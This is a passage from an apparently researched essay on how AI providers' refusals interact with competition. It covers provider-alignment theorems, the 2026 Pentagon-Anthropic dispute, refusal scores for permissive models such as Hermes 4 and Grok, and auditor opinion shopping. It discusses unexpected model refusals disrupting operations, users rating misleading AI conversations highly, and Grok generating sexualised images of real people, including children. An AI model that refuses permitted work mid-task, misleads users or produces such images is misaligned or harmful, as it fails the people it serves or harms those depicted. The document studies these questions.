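user's score ≈ *w*₁ × provider 1's score + *w*₂ × provider 2's score + … + a constant

The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. If the match is never off by more than *ε*, the user loses at most 2*ε* compared with having a perfectly aligned provider. This holds in every Nash equilibrium, where no provider can do better by changing its model while the others keep theirs.

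Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by drug companies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are two drugs, each right for half of all patients. The AIs can tell which patient needs which drug, but the doctor can't. The doctor cares only about the patients, while each company also wants to sell its own drug.

| Prescription | Doctor's score | Company A's score | Company B's score |
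|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A, right for the patient | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| Drug A, wrong for the patient | 40 | 70 | 10 |
| Drug B, right for the patient | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Drug B, wrong for the patient | 40 | 10 | 70 |

In every row, the average of the companies' scores equals the doctor's score. Suppose both AIs always recommend their own company's drug, and the doctor happens to follow company A's. The doctor averages 50, company A 80 and company B 20. Company B can do better by releasing an honest AI. The doctor tests both, switches to the honest one and prescribes the right drug every time, which gives the doctor and both companies an average of 60. Company A loses 20 points but can't win the doctor back, because no AI can offer better advice.

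The same reasoning rules out any lasting arrangement with worse advice. If the doctor averages less than 60, at least one company does too, and that company would gain by being honest.

The condition fails if the providers share a bias. If both companies wanted the doctor to prescribe a drug to patients who needed none, no average of their goals would match the doctor's. AI makers may well share such a bias, since they can all earn more when customers rely on AI for more of their work.

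Collina and colleagues tested the condition on survey data and found that a weighted mix of nine language models' opinions matched people's answers better than any single model did. This is encouraging, but similar opinions on survey questions don't show that the makers' commercial interests cancel out.

The theorem also assumes that users can work out which AI serves them best and draw the right conclusions from its advice. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that this is a demanding assumption. It did not hold for the Claude users who gave high ratings to conversations that had misled them, or for El and Zou's audiences, who had no way to check the claims they read. A doctor who chose the more confident AI without comparing how patients fared might never switch to the honest one.

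The follow-up paper *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to many users with different goals. If providers can give each user a personalised model, every user is well served under a similar condition. The guarantee can fail if each provider must offer everyone the same public model, as with open-weight models.

In a simplified version of their counterexample, two users need the same information. Provider 1 gains one point if the first user makes the right choice, and two points if the second stays uninformed and takes the safe option. Provider 2 has the same preferences with the users swapped. When both public models are uninformative, each provider gets two points. A provider that released an informative model would inform both users and get only one point, so neither does. With personalised models, each provider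 would inform the user it wants informed, and both users would learn what they need.

### Harm to people other than the user

These guarantees protect whoever uses the AI. In both papers, a user's score depends only on the user's own action and the facts of the situation. Competition can make harm to other people more likely.

Suppose the benefits manager scores abolishing appeals at 60, because of the savings, and keeping them at 40. One provider has given its AI a protective disposition and scores abolition at 30 and keeping appeals at 70. A second provider earns more from full automation and scores abolition at 90 and keeping appeals at 10. The providers' average scores are 60 and 40, which match the manager's, so the condition holds. The manager consults the second provider's AI, gets full help and abolishes appeals. The manager's scores don't include the claimants' losses, so under the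 theory the first provider's concern for claimants is just another bias that competition cancels.

If both providers scored abolition at 30 and keeping appeals at 70, no weighted average would favour abolition, and the manager would have no guarantee of getting help. One competitor that favoured abolition strongly enough would restore the guarantee. Collina and colleagues show in the follow-up that only some of the providers in a market need to meet the condition, whatever the others want, so adding a more careful provider does not weaken the guarantee. But the theory assumes that AIs only give advice and the user does the rest. A manager who needs an AI to build the claims system depends on it more heavily, and a refusal could cause more delay than the model allows for.

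Treating the claimants as AI users too does not solve the problem. The follow-up allows for many users but assumes that one user's choice cannot affect another's score, and a manager who abolishes appeals does affect the claimants' scores. The theory also assumes that the actions open to each user are fixed, but abolishing appeals takes an action away from the claimants. Competing AIs might give a claimant excellent advice on how to appeal, but that advice is useless after the manager abolishes appeals.

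Competition could still help if the people responsible for the institution asked the AI themselves. A city council that wants to know whether abolishing appeals would hide wrongful rejections is in the same position as the doctor. If one AI glosses over the risk, a rival can win the council's business by explaining it, as long as the council asks before the manager acts and can tell which answer is better.

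## The Pentagon's replacement of Anthropic in 2026

A national government that dislikes an AI's refusals can switch suppliers, as a city benefits manager can, but it can also try to stop others from using the first supplier. In early 2026 the United States Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its last two limits on military use of Claude. When Anthropic refused, the department turned to rival suppliers, ordered its own offices to remove Claude and declared Anthropic a risk to national security.

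### From contract to ultimatum

Before the dispute, the Pentagon was a satisfied customer, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

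In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law does not address, so a promise to stay within the law would not rule them out. He also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, given the harm a mistake could do.

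Both excluded uses are closer to disempowering instructions than the borderline prompts in the chatbot studies are, because autonomous weapons and automated surveillance make a state less dependent on its soldiers and officials. But Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was narrower than a protective disposition, because it would no longer apply once Claude became reliable enough.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He argued that a supplier should have no veto over military operations, which are the responsibility of the president and the commanders the president appoints. This argument has some force, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company.

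Another objection was practical, that an officer under attack could hardly wait for Anthropic to approve an exception to one of its limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed one. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported that officials likewise called it unworkable to argue with a supplier over individual uses.

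Distrust grew after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Press reports linked the episode to the Maduro raid. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the break that the company had no objection to that use.

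On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

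### Two designations and a removal order

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Department of War and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. The label is meant for suppliers who might compromise government systems, and the department had never before applied it to an American company. Hegseth also barred every company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

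Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, relying on two laws. The next morning Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations separately, because Congress had given the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sole authority over one of them.

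| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a system |
| Court and date | District court in San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
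| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Struck down | Upheld, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The two limits had been in place for two years, during which the department gave the company a top-secret clearance and raised no concern about its reliability. Officials first spoke of a supply chain risk after the dispute reached the press. Lin also noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security only days before declaring it a threat. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but found no lawful basis for the wider penalties.

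The D.C. Circuit case, also called *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), depended largely on the meaning of the word "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can manipulate a product without any bad motive, so Anthropic met the legal standard by shaping what Claude will and won't do. On free speech, Katsas found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

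Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside sabotage and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so Henderson read that word as covering only similar acts of deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its contract. Henderson also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns of the same danger to other contractors.

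The dissent seems to fit the purpose of the law better, since a restriction the buyer reads in a contract before signing is not a hidden threat. The majority's best answer is that a system can fail in a military operation whatever its maker intended, and that judges are poorly placed to second-guess the Secretary about that risk.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

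The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the two courts can both be right about the definitions, but their accounts of the government's motive conflict. That conflict affects what other developers should learn from the case. If Lin is right, a company that refused quietly might have lost its contract and little else. If Katsas is right, refusing the term would have led to the designation even without the publicity.

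### Contract terms and trained refusals

The Pentagon objected to two clauses in its contract with Anthropic. Lin called them "purely contractual", because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used Claude. Once the department or its contractor has installed a model, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. If an officer had told Claude to sift through Americans' messages, the department would have breached one of the clauses, but only Claude's training could have led it to refuse.

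The appeals court nevertheless worried about refusals by the model itself. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

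Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch". The court answered that the department would need newer versions of Claude, and that Anthropic could build new restrictions into each of them. The department and outside cloud providers test every new version before using it, but they can miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances, and such circumstances often arise in combat. The concern is therefore reasonable, but a replacement could also refuse at a bad moment. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

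The majority's reasoning applies more directly to trained refusals than to the clauses that started the dispute, because a trained refusal can make a model stop work in the middle of an operation and a clause cannot. A company that trained its model to refuse orders for mass surveillance would be making a product that declines a task the buyer wants, which is roughly what the majority meant by manipulation. Henderson's reading would protect a company that told the buyer about this training in advance.

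Government users had already met real refusals in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency's suppliers to make the model usable for its work, and kept the agency as a customer because the resulting system refused less. Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the outcome.

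If Claude had been refusing legitimate public health questions, removing those refusals took away no protection. But the same remedy would also remove refusals that do protect people. A benefits agency that complained about an AI's refusal to abolish appeals could ask its supplier for a version suited to its "mission", and a supplier that wanted to keep the contract might provide one.

### What the replacements agreed to

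Before the break, Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems, through the defence contractor Palantir. OpenAI, Google and xAI supplied models for unclassified work and had lifted their ordinary safeguards for it. Axios reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted "all lawful use" at any level of classification. The Pentagon then made a deal to put xAI's Grok model on the classified cloud.

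OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Hegseth's order. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) describes the limits OpenAI said would apply to the contract.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's account of its deal |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No directing of autonomous weapons; "human responsibility" for the use of force |
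| Other automated decisions | No separate exclusion | No high-stakes automated systems that track behaviour |
| Means of enforcement | Usage terms that Anthropic could not enforce technically | Use only on cloud networks, OpenAI's own safeguards, and OpenAI staff with security clearances |

By this account, OpenAI obtained nearly everything Anthropic had asked for, and OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic could not have reached the same deal. A difference in wording may be one reason. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "human responsibility for the use of force", which is close to existing Pentagon policy calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Bloomberg judged that this was weaker than Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons, since a commander can be responsible for a weapon that chooses its own targets.

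Anthropic also worried about who would interpret the limits. A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg Government that the Pentagon had offered to include some of Anthropic's language, but Anthropic thought the department could still set the restrictions aside when it saw fit. OpenAI's limits may have the same weakness, because officials firmly insisted on all lawful uses. In a memo to employees, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, since his company had just lost the Pentagon as a customer.

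OpenAI may still have gained a better chance of noticing violations than Anthropic had, because OpenAI's staff work alongside the users and the company runs its own safeguards on the network. Anthropic's stricter terms depended on the department's willingness to follow them, so OpenAI's weaker but checkable limits could prevent more harm.

### What the refusal changed

The Pentagon can move ordinary work, such as summarising documents, to other suppliers, but this is not leakage, because Anthropic never refused that work. xAI's agreement gave the department a supplier for any lawful surveillance or autonomous weapons work. If Grok was good enough, Anthropic's refusal could delay such work but not prevent it.

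It is hard to say how much harm the refusal prevented, because the Pentagon asked for a general permission rather than help with a particular operation. Officials may have wanted to use Claude for mass surveillance, or only to settle who decides on such uses. In the second case, the refusal prevented little immediate harm, and its effect depends on what later governments do with the permission.

Anthropic's refusal may have influenced the other contracts. The Pentagon had just cut off the only model on its classified systems and needed a replacement, which put OpenAI in a good position to ask for limits. Altman also asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. But the dispute could equally have made other suppliers more compliant. One participant acknowledged to Axios that the fight with Anthropic was useful for setting the tone of talks with its three rivals.

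Anthropic's refusal also brought the issue into public view. Former military leaders, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google were among those who filed briefs supporting the company in the D.C. Circuit. If Anthropic had accepted the clause, the public would have had much less reason to discuss whether the law allows AI-assisted surveillance of Americans. For gradual disempowerment, this public attention could matter more than the delay, because people have to notice a change before they can correct it.

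### How long Claude stayed in use

The Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately. A senior official admitted before the break with Anthropic that doing so would be massively disruptive, and Hegseth's order required Anthropic to keep supplying the military for up to six months. The 180-day deadline in the removal order passed on 1 September 2026. Offices had instructions to finish sooner if they could, but some may have missed the deadline.

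In the meantime, the courts disagreed about whether the ban could take effect. On 26 March Lin suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the first designation, but left the department free to switch suppliers by lawful means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were unwilling to manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict to spare one company a "relatively contained" financial harm.

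Meanwhile, parts of the government were moving back towards Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. Within weeks of the removal order, according to press reports cited by the district court, the National Security Agency, part of the Department of War, had begun to deploy Mythos.

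This suggests that a maker with a clearly better product can refuse some requests without losing the customer altogether, and that the Pentagon's defection was slower and less complete than Hegseth's announcement implied. But Anthropic's advantage depended on its lead in a particular skill, and a rival could catch up at any time. A benefits agency that needs routine claims processing would find adequate substitutes more easily than a spy agency looking for rare software flaws.

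### Lost contracts and new customers

The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic told the district court that its 2026 revenue could fall by "multiple billions of dollars" if the full restrictions stood. It said it could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients.

Reuters reported in September that, according to Anthropic, the designation had already cost it billions in lost business. In the court record, however, the figure was a forecast of losses if all the measures took effect, and Lin's order in March had suspended several of them. Anthropic also had a reason to give a high estimate, because it needed to show the court that the measures were harmful.

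The documented losses are smaller. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions or doubts about the consequences of working with it. After the September ruling, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, so further losses could follow.

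Even a loss of $2 billion, the low end of "multiple billions", would be twenty times the yearly ceiling of the original agreement. Some of the difference is military work through partners such as Palantir. The Pentagon could have ended that work just by choosing another model. The rest would come from customers that did not object to Anthropic's limits but feared losing government business. A government can make other customers leave too, an effect the formula for a maker's expected cost omits because it treats each customer's departure as independent.

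Few customers have the Pentagon's power to forbid private companies to deal with an AI's maker. A city agency that disliked an AI's objections could only cancel its contract and perhaps complain to neighbouring cities. The Pentagon's reaction is therefore a poor guide to what a company would lose from an ordinary refusal, but a better guide to what could happen when a model refuses a national government, the customer most able to reduce people's control over their institutions.

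Consumers moved in the opposite direction after OpenAI announced its deal. Press reports put the one-day rise in ChatGPT uninstalls at 295%, and downloads of Claude also increased. A rise of that size means almost four times the usual number of uninstalls, but this could still be a small share of users. If, hypothetically, one user in a thousand removes the app on a normal day, about four in a thousand would have done so that day, and 99.6% would have kept it. The figure also does not show how many people later reinstalled ChatGPT or kept paying for a subscription after deleting the app.

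At $20 a month, a common price for a chatbot subscription, Anthropic would need about 417,000 new subscribers who stayed for a full year to cover a loss of $100 million. Covering a loss of $2 billion would take more than eight million. Most people who download a chatbot use the free version, so even a very large surge in downloads might not cover either loss.

Anthropic may have gained more from its standing with engineers. Bloomberg Government reported that technology workers supported the company and urged Amazon and Microsoft to take the same position. AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, and employees have forced companies to change course before, as when Google withdrew from the military's Project Maven in 2018. A developer that gave in to the Pentagon might have kept its contract but lost some of the people who build its models.

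The consumers who switched to Claude could admire Anthropic's refusal without giving up anything they wanted, because they had not asked Claude to watch anyone or control a weapon. The users in Pasch's study, who voted against ethical refusals by a wide margin, were reacting to refusals of their own requests. Someone who moved to Claude in protest could still leave the first time it refused them.

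## Products that refuse less, from Grok to open-weight models

If refusals drive users away, a product that refuses less should be able to attract them. Nous Research tried this with its open-weight model Hermes 4, and xAI with its hosted chatbot Grok. Both refused far less than their rivals in 2025, but only Grok became popular, and it had other advantages.

### Hermes 4 and its refusal scores

Nous Research released the Hermes 4 models in August 2025. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin et al., 2025) describes them as "neutrally-aligned" and criticises GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 for adding disclaimers even when a prompt is clearly fictional.

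To compare models, Nous wrote 166 prompts in 32 categories of requests that leading models usually refuse. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reply was a refusal. A model earns points for answering, except in three categories, including suicide and harm to minors, where it earns points for refusing.

| Model | Weights | Score (higher mostly means fewer refusals) |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B, with reasoning | Open | 57.1 |
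| Grok 4 | Closed | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, without reasoning | Open | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Open | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 17.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Closed | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 5.6 |

Nous designed the test around requests that rival models refuse, so those models' low scores are weak evidence of how often they refuse in ordinary use. The scores are also no guide to how a model would respond to an order to abolish benefit appeals, because leading models don't usually refuse such orders.

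Open-weight models are not always more permissive. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is open-weight, has the lowest score in the table. But anyone can retrain an open-weight model. Hermes 4 405B, which Nous built on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, scored more than twice as high as Meta's model.

Hermes 4 was capable, but not the best open model. It correctly answered 70.6% of a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 78.1% for DeepSeek R1, and solved 61.4% of a set of coding problems, compared with 71.8%. A user who chose Hermes 4 over DeepSeek R1 would have got fewer refusals but somewhat weaker answers.

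### What people use open-weight models for

OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models from different makers. Switching between them takes little effort, so it is a good place to see what users choose. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed about 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The researchers, who worked at OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, could see which model handled each request but not the text itself.

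Open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens by late 2025. Role-play, including interactive stories and games, made up about 52% of their use, followed by programming. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that role-players favour open models partly because content filters restrict these models less.

Closed models' share of role-play fell from about 70% in May 2025 to about 42% late in the year, while they kept most of the programming work. This is consistent with refusals driving users away, since fiction is more likely than code to trigger a refusal. It also fits the market model by Kireyev and Vitorino, in which refusals let weaker open models compete for risky prompts.

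But role-play also uses a lot of tokens, so a low price matters a great deal. Only about 15% of role-play tokens were labeled "adult", although the classifier processed just the first 1,000 characters of each prompt and probably missed some stories that became explicit later.

Open models have since gained much more of the traffic. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), a compilation of OpenRouter's daily figures for ten leading developers, puts open models' share at 40% in March 2026 and 60% by mid-June. OpenRouter reports that DeepSeek received 26.5% of requests in the week beginning 19 October. Together with five other developers that publish many of their models' weights, it received about 48%.

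OpenRouter's data probably overstate the popularity of open models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) decided against using the data because OpenRouter's user base is limited and its figures are skewed towards models that developers can't easily get elsewhere. The data leave out usage by large companies that buy access to Claude or GPT directly from the maker, as well as usage of models that organisations run on their own servers.

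### Price, privacy, customisation or fewer refusals

Open models may be growing partly because they refuse less, but there are other possible reasons. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists privacy, security, control and the freedom to modify a model as reasons, and attributes a significant share of the growth to better performance for the price.

The evidence on how price affects use is mixed. Aubakirova and colleagues found that models on OpenRouter with a 10% lower price were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. But the models varied widely in quality, so this does not show what would happen if one model became cheaper. Free offers seem to have a much stronger effect. Two of the ten most-used models in OpenRouter's October ranking were free versions, and use of one had grown more than tenfold in a week.

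Privacy can explain little of the growth on OpenRouter, because the service sends prompts to outside hosts. An agency that wanted to keep claimants' records in-house would download a model instead. Customisation also seems to matter more for downloads than for use on OpenRouter. Longpre and colleagues found rapid growth among groups that adapt and repackage other developers' models, while the top-ranked models on OpenRouter are mostly the developers' standard versions.

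The most permissive open models are not among the most used, which suggests that fewer refusals are not the main attraction. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in the same month that Nous released Hermes 4. By the end of November 2025, OpenAI's open models had handled 1.65 trillion tokens on OpenRouter. Nous was not among the top ten open-model developers, so all its models together had handled less than 0.82 trillion over the whole year. OpenAI is far better known, so the comparison is uneven, but a high refusal rate did not prevent wide use.

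Users also change models often for reasons unrelated to refusals. Aubakirova and colleagues found that even in the most loyal groups of new users, such as those who started with Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, only about 40% were still using the model five months later. Some DeepSeek users left and came back, apparently after trying alternatives.

Switching AI models to save money can contribute to gradual disempowerment as much as switching in anger over a refusal. If a benefits agency moves to a cheaper model that lacks a protective disposition, claimants lose any protection the old model gave them, even if the old model never refused anything. A maker that wants many institutions to use its protective model therefore has to compete on price and quality as well as on how the model refuses.

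### How far open models lag behind

A customer who moves to an open model usually gives up some capability. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap on Epoch's capability index was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The true gap is probably larger, because companies also have unreleased closed models.

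The lag varies by skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reported that in July the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found eight to ten months on private tests but only four to six on public ones, so public tests may overstate open models' abilities.

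These estimates suggest that if every closed developer refused a task that only the best closed models can do, an open model would probably be able to do it within a year. The capability gap causes no delay for work that open models can already do. This probably includes routine claims processing, so an agency's main obstacle there would be the cost of installing and testing a new system.

An agency that found the standard version of an open model too cautious would have many alternatives. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) counted 3,471 original models with safeguards removed and 8,164 repackaged copies on the sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. These figures don't show how many people use such models. Their makers aimed to remove refusals of sexual, violent or criminal requests, and nobody knows how well the same changes would remove a disposition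 to protect appeals.

### Grok's growth

Grok is a less restricted model that a large company offers to the public, and people can use it without installing anything. SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, xAI, said in its 2026 share-offering filing that modes such as Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode are meant to produce "more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs", as quoted by PC Gamer.

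Grok's audience grew quickly in the year before the filing. Kantrowitz (2026) and Fortune (2026) reported market share estimates for chatbot apps from the research firm Apptopia.

| App | January 2025 | January 2026 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 69.1% | 45.3% | −23.8 |
| Gemini | 14.7% | 25.2% | +10.5 |
| Grok | 1.6% | 15.2% | +13.6 |

Grok gained more than Gemini, which is consistent with a demand for fewer refusals. But Gemini also grew strongly, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro scored less than half as high as Grok 4 on Nous's test. Grok also had the advantage of being built into the social network X. By March 2026, roughly 550 million people used X or Grok each month, and 117 million of them used Grok's AI features, according to askhoma's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*.

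In one OpenRouter snapshot from 2025, xAI had the largest share of tokens of any developer, at 28.6%. It had been giving away one of its programming models, which Aubakirova and colleagues therefore left out of a comparison of programming models. By October 2026, no Grok model was among the ten most used, and xAI's share of requests was below 1.8%. Grok's reputation for permissiveness evidently did not keep these users, most of whom wanted help with code.

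### The sexualised-image scandal

In late December 2025, users on X began asking Grok to digitally undress people in photographs. According to a press article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), one research group estimated that Grok produced more than three million sexualised images, over 23,000 of them of children. The group extrapolated these totals from a sample containing 101 sexualised images of children. Its count included pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as well as more explicit ones.

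The scandal did not stop Grok's growth. Molla reported in *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google's app store rankings* that the app became more popular even as critics called for its removal. A broader Apptopia measure, cited in Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026), puts Grok's US share at 1.9% in January 2025, 14% in December 2025 and 17.8% in January 2026. About three quarters of that rise came before the month of the scandal, but the 3.8-point gain in that month was more than three times the previous monthly average.

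Some of the new users may have wanted to make such images, and others may have heard of Grok for the first time. The figures don't show how many users were in each group or how many kept using Grok.

xAI did not remain as permissive as it had been. It said in January that it had added measures to block requests for sexualised images of real people. In April The Jerusalem Post reported that investigations were continuing in Canada, Britain, Brazil, California and elsewhere, and that US lawmakers had asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores.

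In a May filing, SpaceX disclosed that it had set aside roughly $530 million for probable legal losses, only part of which relates to complaints about Grok's images, according to Particle's *SpaceX Tells Investors Grok’s Loose Guardrails Create Legal Risk*. SpaceX also warned that it could lose access to some markets because of the investigations, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access* reported.

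### What permissiveness gained and cost

Even if the whole $530 million came from the image scandal, it would amount to about $4.50 for each of Grok's 117 million monthly users. That is less than a quarter of a $20 monthly subscription, though most chatbot users pay nothing. The $530 million is also only about 0.03% of the $1.75 trillion valuation that SpaceX was seeking. A loss of that size could bankrupt a small developer, but a company as large as SpaceX could treat it as a cost of growth. Being shut out of a large country would cost the company far more.

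Grok's permissiveness may also have put off business customers. Particle mentions weak adoption of Grok by companies, which have reason to avoid a supplier associated with abusive images. But weak adoption could equally reflect Grok's quality or late start. The Pentagon, by contrast, wanted fewer restrictions, and xAI won classified work after accepting "all lawful use".

The legal penalties that made xAI restrict Grok were for a kind of harm that is easy to recognise. A woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself knows that someone has wronged her, and can complain to a regulator or sue. A benefits claimant who gets a rejection letter and has no way to appeal may never learn that an AI helped to abolish appeals. The benefits office probably acted within the law, so no regulator would investigate the AI's maker. Such penalties therefore give makers little reason to refuse disempowering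 instructions.

An AI company can also be strict about some requests and permissive about others. It could block sexual images, avoiding most of the legal trouble xAI has faced, and still carry out every lawful order from a paying institution. This may well be the most profitable combination for a company that sells to businesses and governments, but it would not protect people's control over those institutions.

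The case for refusing less is weaker in ordinary work than in role-play or image-making, because many people used gpt-oss-120b even though it had one of the lowest scores on Nous's test. A developer with a good, inexpensive model could probably let it object occasionally to disempowering instructions without losing many customers, as long as the objections did not block work those customers needed every day.

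## Companies that shop for auditors and credit ratings

A company that sells shares to the public must hire an auditor, an outside accountant who checks its annual accounts and gives an opinion on them. A company that issues bonds usually pays a credit rating agency to assess how likely it is to repay. Investors rely on both the opinion and the rating, but the company chooses and pays the auditor and the agency, and it can hire another if it dislikes the result. Opinion shopping means approaching several auditors or agencies and using the one that gives the answer the company wants.

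A benefits manager who takes a refused instruction to a second AI is acting much like a company that shops for a favorable auditor or credit rating. Researchers have studied opinion shopping by companies since at least the early 1980s, so they know far more about how often it succeeds and how well rules against it work than anyone yet knows about the same behavior with AI.

### How honest opinions become biased

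Shopping works even if every judge is honest. Suppose a bond deserves a score of 70 out of 100, and three agencies each estimate that score with an independent error. The errors average zero and have a standard deviation of σ. The issuer, meaning the company selling the bond, sees all three scores and publishes the highest. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the published score is too high by an average of

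3σ / (2√π) ≈ 0.85σ

If σ is 10 points, the published score averages 78.5. The bias comes entirely from the issuer's choice, since no agency has exaggerated its score. The bias would be 0.56σ with two agencies, 1.54σ with ten and about 2.5σ with a hundred, so each extra opinion adds less than the one before.

The bias also shrinks if the agencies tend to make the same mistakes. If any two agencies' errors have a correlation of *r*, the average bias with three agencies is 0.85σ × √(1 − *r*), so a correlation of 0.75 cuts it in half.

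An investor who knew that the issuer had asked three agencies could subtract 0.85σ from the published score. But investors often see only that score and can't tell how many others the issuer rejected.

### Auditor changes after unfavourable opinions

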